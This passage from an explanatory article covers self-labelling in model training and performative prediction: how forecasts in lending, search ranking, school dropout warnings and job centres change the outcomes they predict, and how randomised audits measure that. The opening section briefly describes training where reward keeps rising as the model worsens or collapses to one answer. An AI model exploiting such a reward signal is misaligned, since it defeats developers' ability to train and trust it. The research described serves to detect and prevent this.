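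### Slower teachers, earlier stops and some real answers

Another approach takes the labels from an older or slowly updated copy of the model. This adds no new knowledge about the questions, but it weakens the feedback between the model's answers and its labels. If the copy is frozen, a model that starts answering 0 to everything will lose its reward on every question where the copy's answer wasn't 0.

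The delay can make training updates worse. After 20 steps of training, Wilson and colleagues compared labels from the original model with the current model's votes. The original model's labels were almost as accurate, at 33% compared with 35%, but the resulting update contained only 63% of the correct update, compared with 98% for current votes. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Co-rewarding-II, which uses a slowly updated copy of the model, did worse than self-voting on the two smaller models and slightly better on the two larger ones.

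Stopping training early can keep most of the gains if someone knows when to stop. The training reward doesn't show when, because it can keep rising as the model gets worse. Rahman and colleagues recommend checking whether the reward has levelled off while performance on other tests stays flat. Those tests need known answers, so the outside information comes from a small answer key that the model never trains on. The key can prevent a collapse, but it won't correct wrong answers the model has already settled on.

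A partial answer key can also help during training. Rahman and colleagues replaced up to 90% of the correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on maths and science with 70% of the labels replaced. Llama models did clearly worse once half the labels were wrong, and so did Qwen models on problems about graphs. The remaining correct labels may not fully explain Qwen's improvement, since Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

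The outside information can also come before self-voting starts. Majority-vote rewards on maths didn't improve Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Rahman and colleagues then trained the base version of the same model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and on detailed reasoning for about 43,500 problems, keeping only examples with correct final answers. After this, self-voting improved the model on other maths problems. Training it on only the final solutions to the same problems, without the detailed reasoning, wasn't enough.

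If a developer can label only a few questions, Hwang and colleagues suggest using their forecasts to find ones whose outcome is still open. They haven't tested this, but the timing of the labels should matter. Once every attempt at a question gives the same wrong answer, even grading against an answer key produces no update under GRPO, because all the attempts earn the same reward of 0.

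## Measuring how much a prediction changes its outcome

A bank's repayment records may include outcomes that the bank's own predictions helped cause. To measure how much of a prediction's accuracy came from influence rather than foresight, an evaluator must know what would have happened under a different prediction. The records of a working system usually don't include this information.

### Two explanations for the same records

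Suppose a bank's model forecasts a 20% risk of default for applicants with low savings and 10% for those with high savings. The bank charges the first group a high interest rate and the second the ordinary rate, and both forecasts turn out to be right.

| Explanation | Low savings, forecast 20% | High savings, forecast 10% | Low savings, if the forecast had been 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model foresaw the extra defaults | 20% | 10% | 20% |
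| The model caused the extra defaults | 20% | 10% | 10% |

The bank can observe the default rates in the first two columns, and they are the same under both explanations. Only the last column differs, and the bank can't observe it because no applicant with low savings ever got a forecast of 10%. Making more loans wouldn't help the bank tell which explanation is right, because every new applicant with low savings would get the same forecast as earlier applicants with low savings.

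Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that this problem is general. Let M(x, ŷ) be the expected outcome for a person with features x who receives the prediction ŷ. If the deployed model is a fixed function f of the features, the records can only be used to estimate M(x, f(x)). A formula that uses only the features can reproduce these values exactly, so no amount of such data can rule out that the prediction has no effect.

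They also show that a naive attempt to measure the effect can give a misleading result. In a simulation based on American census data, the outcome was a weighted sum of people's features plus α times the prediction. The deployed model was also a weighted sum of the features. They then trained a second model to predict the outcome from both the features and the first model's predictions, and it put all the weight on the predictions. Even if α were zero, this second model would imply that raising someone's predicted income by $1,000 raises their real income by $1,000. A model trained without the predictions had smaller errors.

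### What breaks the tie

The most direct solution is to add some randomness to the predictions. Applicants with the same savings can then receive different forecasts, and any average difference in their outcomes must come from the forecasts. The bank can use this data to evaluate a new model as long as the old model had some chance of making each of the new model's forecasts. The correction for police patrols had a similar limit, since it couldn't help with a district that officers never visited.

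In the simulations, a little randomness in the predictions was enough to estimate their effect on outcomes, but most simulations used 200,000 records. With a few hundred records, small random variations in the forecast would give a very imprecise estimate. Randomising credit scores would also mean charging people random interest rates, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that lending regulations currently prohibit this.

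They identify two other conditions under which the effect can be measured without randomness. One is that the deployed model is more complex than the direct relationship between features and outcome. Suppose that, for a feature x, the prediction is x² + x and the outcome is 2.5x + 0.5x². If the feature's direct effect on the outcome is linear, the x² term in the outcome must come from the prediction. That term is half as large in the outcome as in the prediction, so each unit of prediction adds 0.5 to the outcome. The remaining 2x is the feature's direct effect.

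Without an experiment, this method depends heavily on the assumption that the direct effect is a straight line. The records can't confirm that assumption, because they would look exactly the same if the direct effect were 2.5x + 0.5x² and the prediction had no effect.

The other condition is that predictions come in separate categories, such as "at risk" and "not at risk", while the features vary continuously. A school might flag every student whose attendance is below 80%. Students at 79.9% and 80.1% are almost identical, so if 76% of those just below the line graduate and 70% of those just above it do, the flag has probably raised graduation by about six percentage points. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It fails if another programme uses the same cut-off, and it measures the effect only near the line. A student with 40% attendance may respond very differently, and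 applying the estimate to them requires assuming the flag affects everyone equally.

All three approaches also assume that a prediction about one person doesn't affect anyone else, and that people don't change their features in response to predictions. Most importantly, the approaches require recorded predictions. Benchmark datasets rarely include these, so even an analyst with perfect outcome data may be unable to use any of the three.

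### How many people a test needs

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose testing for influence before anyone trains a model. An organisation assigns one of two predictions to each person at random, acts on it and compares the outcomes of the two groups. If the outcome occurs at rates a and b in the two groups, their estimate of the minimum number of people per group is

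N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

The 3.84 is the threshold for a chi-squared test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The formula gives 98 people per group if the prediction raises the default rate from 10% to 20%, and about 7,200 if it raises the rate from 10% to 11%.

These groups are too small for a dependable test. At the size the formula gives, the expected difference only just reaches the detection threshold, so the test will miss a real effect about half the time because of random variation. To detect it 80% of the time, the organisation needs about twice as many people, or 200 per group in the first case.

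Some effects are too small to detect with the number of people available, and Gower-Winter and Krempl call these cases "regions of indistinguishability". In their simulations, effects close to zero went undetected even with 10,000 people per group. A negative result therefore means only that the effect is probably smaller than the test could detect.

The test can also miss large effects that cancel out. If a warning raises the graduation rate of half the students from 60% to 70% and lowers that of the other half from 60% to 50%, the average stays at 60%. Gower-Winter and Krempl assume for their basic test that the effect is the same for everyone. Comparing the two predictions within smaller groups would relax this assumption but require more people.

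### Estimating the whole map

Choosing the best model takes more than a test for influence, because the deployer needs an estimate of the whole distribution map. Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method for cases where the data shift in proportion to the model's parameters:

1. Deploy many models with randomly chosen parameters, and estimate how much the data shift for each unit of each parameter. Then deploy a model with every parameter set to zero, to collect data without the shift.
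2. For any candidate model, add its estimated shift to the unshifted data and calculate its loss. Choose the candidate with the lowest loss.

The second stage needs no further deployments. In the biased coin example, a forecaster could deploy θ = 0 and see heads 70% of the time when the feature is +1, then deploy θ = 0.5 and see heads 80% of the time. A straight line through these two points gives the chance of heads for every other θ. The forecaster can then calculate that the expected squared error is lowest at θ = 0.333, which is the optimal model and which retraining never finds.

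For a model with d parameters and a tolerated excess loss of Δ, the two-stage method needs a number of samples proportional to d/Δ when the data have about as many dimensions as the model. The alternative, the trial-and-error blind search described earlier, needs roughly d²/Δ². With ten parameters and a tolerance of 0.01, these expressions equal 1,000 and 1,000,000, but the actual sample sizes also depend on constants that differ between the methods.

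Miller and colleagues compared the methods on the simulated lender described earlier. When applicants could barely change their features, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand samples, while blind search hadn't fully converged after a million. When applicants could change them easily, the two-stage method was only slightly less accurate, and blind search did no better than a trivial model. But the test favoured the two-stage method, because the simulated applicants changed their features by the same kind of linear rule that the method assumes.

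### When the estimated map is wrong

Real people are unlikely to follow such a rule exactly. In *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, Lin and Zrnic (2023) show that the chosen model's performative risk exceeds the lowest possible risk by at most

2 × (misspecification error + statistical error).

The statistical error comes from limited data. For a broad class of problems, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as many observations. The misspecification error comes from assuming the wrong kind of map, and it remains however much data the deployer collects.

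They illustrate this with another coin. A forecaster announces a chance of heads θ, and the true chance is 0.5 + μθ + ηθ². The forecaster wrongly assumes a straight line, 0.5 + βθ, and fits it by trying announcements spread evenly from 0% to 100%. With unlimited data, β is μ + 0.75η. Setting μ to 0.1 and η to 0.2 gives β = 0.25 and the following results:

| Announced chance | True chance | Chance according to the line | True expected squared error | Error according to the line |
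|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 68.75% | 68.75% | 0.219 | 0.219 |
| 100% | 80% | 75% | 0.200 | 0.250 |

According to the line, 75% is the best announcement. The forecaster deploys it and gets heads 68.75% of the time, exactly as expected, although announcing 100% would have a lower error. Checking the line only at 75% would therefore make it seem correct. The error would be visible in the data from the first stage, because when the announcement was close to 100%, the coin landed heads much more often than the line predicts.

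The mistake does little harm here, since the chosen forecast's error is only 0.019 above the minimum. Lin and Zrnic argue that, in general, a somewhat wrong map can be better than none. Blind search avoids misspecification, but its guaranteed error can shrink extremely slowly as data accumulates. For one such algorithm with ten parameters, halving that error takes about 2,000 times as many observations. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) adds a bound on the distance between the chosen model and the true optimum, but that bound also depends on how wrong the assumed map is.

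### How far a search engine can move clicks

A regulator may care more about how much influence a firm has than about finding the best model. Performative power measures this influence as the largest average change the firm could cause in its users' behaviour by changing its algorithm.

*Performative Power* takes an estimate for search advertising from a 2015 study by Narayanan and Kalyanam. They estimated from observational data that moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first gained it 0.0048 clicks per impression, a 21% increase over the second-slot average of 0.0233. The platform decides which advertisement goes where, so its performative power is at least 0.0048, and could be higher if another arrangement would move more clicks.

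The number of clicks at each position in ordinary search results can't show how much the position itself affects clicks. A search engine puts the results it considers most relevant at the top, and users might have chosen those results anyway. This is the bank's problem again, because relevance affects both the ranking and the clicks.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, solved this by building a browser extension that randomly rearranged participants' search results in the background, as an update to the search algorithm might. Comparing clicks under different arrangements isolated the effect of the arrangement without the search engine's cooperation. They analysed tens of thousands of clicks and used the European Commission's antitrust investigation into Google's comparison shopping service as their case study.

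The design has two limits that matter for regulation. People who install a research extension may search differently from everyone else. The extension also measures only users' immediate response to a new order of search results, but websites would respond to a permanent change too, for example by buying more advertisements.

### Accurate warnings and graduation in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System that used more than 40 features to give a risk score to every student in grades 6 to 9. The state's education department maintained that the scores could lead to help that would keep students in school. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that schools had no guidelines for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help students received because of them.

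Without such records, the accuracy of the scores is hard to interpret. If a student flagged as high-risk drops out, the forecast was right, but the student may have received no help or help that didn't work. Schools could therefore be ignoring a warning system that is accurate. To find out whether the system raises graduation rates, researchers have to estimate how many students would have graduated without it.

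In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the system using nearly a decade of its data and models. In the version published in 2025, they question whether individual scores add much where inequality drives the outcomes. They argue that a simpler way of directing help would be enough, even if individual predictions are highly accurate and effective help exists. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that, because Wisconsin is highly segregated, data about whole schools or districts can predict dropout just as reliably.

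Suppose two schools have 100 students each, and 40 would drop out of the first and 4 out of the second. Offering everyone at the first school a place on a support programme reaches 40 of the 44 students who need it. With the same 100 places, even a perfect individual score could reach only four more. The score would be more valuable if places were expensive, because it could pick out the 44 and leave the other 56 places unused. So its value depends on the budget and the differences between schools as well as its accuracy.

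### Changing people while learning from them

Organisations often try a model on a small group before using it more widely. In *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues study how much organisations can learn from such a trial when people in the trial, the wider population or both react to the predictions.

In one of their examples, a job centre predicts who will stay unemployed and sends those people on training courses. If the courses work, the centre's records increasingly describe people it has already helped. A model retrained on these records may do badly with new clients. Let n be the number of people in the sample and m the largest number whose data change in any round. The bound on the model's extra error with new people has two parts. The first shrinks as n grows, but the second depends on m/n, the largest share of people whose data change in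 any round, and shrinks only if that share does.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this with records of 60,147 German residents who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them (3%). With 95% confidence, the upper bound on the extra error was about 0.30, of which 0.01 came from sampling and 0.29 from the changes. This bound is large, since always forecasting 50% gives an error of 0.69 on the same logarithmic scale. The bound doesn't estimate the actual extra error, and the records didn't include any predictions that could have caused the changes.

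The ceiling is so high partly because the theory allows the trial group and the population to react in opposite ways. Suppose a navigation app predicts that drivers will take a certain bridge. Half would take it anyway, and one in ten reacts to the prediction. If everyone who reacts in the trial follows the prediction, but everyone who reacts in the wider population does the opposite, 55% of drivers in the trial take the bridge and only 45% in the population do. The trial would have correctly measured the share of people who react, but its retrained forecast would be ten percentage points too high for the population.

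Such a reversal is unlikely if the trial group is a large random sample and each person reacts independently. It is more plausible when reactions depend on scale, as with the back road that jams only once thousands of drivers take it.

Rodemann and colleagues therefore recommend using the original model, trained before anyone reacted, to make predictions for new people, and using the later data to estimate how many people will react. This gives the best guarantee but not necessarily the best forecasts. In the biased coin example, each retrained model forecasts more accurately than the original. The original model is safer only if the deployer can't assume that other people will react as the trial group did.

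The organisation can also reduce the trade-off between changing people and learning about them by leaving some people alone. The job centre can learn how clients do without a course from those it didn't send on one, if it chose them at random.

### What an audit needs

The simplest audit keeps calculating and storing everyone's score but hides the scores of a randomly chosen group from decision-makers. Like the hidden answers of a counterfactual oracle, the hidden scores can't affect the outcome, so their accuracy reflects only how well they predict it. The difference in outcomes between the two groups measures the effect of using the scores.

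In the lending example, the bank would charge the ordinary rate to a random half of the applicants with a 20% forecast and the high rate to the rest. Suppose each group has 200 people. If the applicants were already riskier, as the model predicted, the audit would leave the bank with about 20 more defaults than the ordinary rate was meant to cover. If the high rate caused the extra defaults, about 20 would occur in the high-rate group, but those borrowers would have been charged that rate without the audit.

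Withholding a useful warning is harder to justify. Suppose a school's warnings raise the graduation rate of flagged students from 60% to 70%. A test with an 80% chance of detecting this needs about 360 students per group, so around 36 students in the group that gets no warnings would miss out on graduating. If the warnings raise the rate by only one percentage point, the test needs about 37,500 students per group, and around 375 would miss out. The total harm is greater for the smaller effect because the number of students needed grows faster than the harm to each student shrinks.

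If a school can help only half the students it flags, it can choose them by lottery. The same number of students get help as before, and the rest form a comparison group. Where withholding help would be unacceptable, the school can instead compare students just above and below an existing cut-off, though this measures the effect only near the cut-off. Keeping the groups separate can also be difficult. A teacher who learns from the scores which problems to look for may also help students whose scores are hidden, which would make the effect look too small. Some medical trials randomise caregivers instead of patients to deal with a similar problem.

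A prediction can affect how people measure an outcome as well as the outcome itself. If teachers see a student's risk score before marking that student's work, higher marks may reflect more learning or more generous marking. Comparing these marks with those of students whose scores were withheld doesn't separate the two effects. Examiners who haven't seen the scores could mark both groups' work instead.

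Independent measurement costs money and can intrude on people's privacy, but it doesn't require denying anyone help. It can't replace the withheld group, however, because an examiner can measure how much a student has learned but not how much they would have learned without the warning. An organisation can reduce the cost by independently measuring outcomes for only a random sample of each group, although a smaller sample makes small effects harder to detect.
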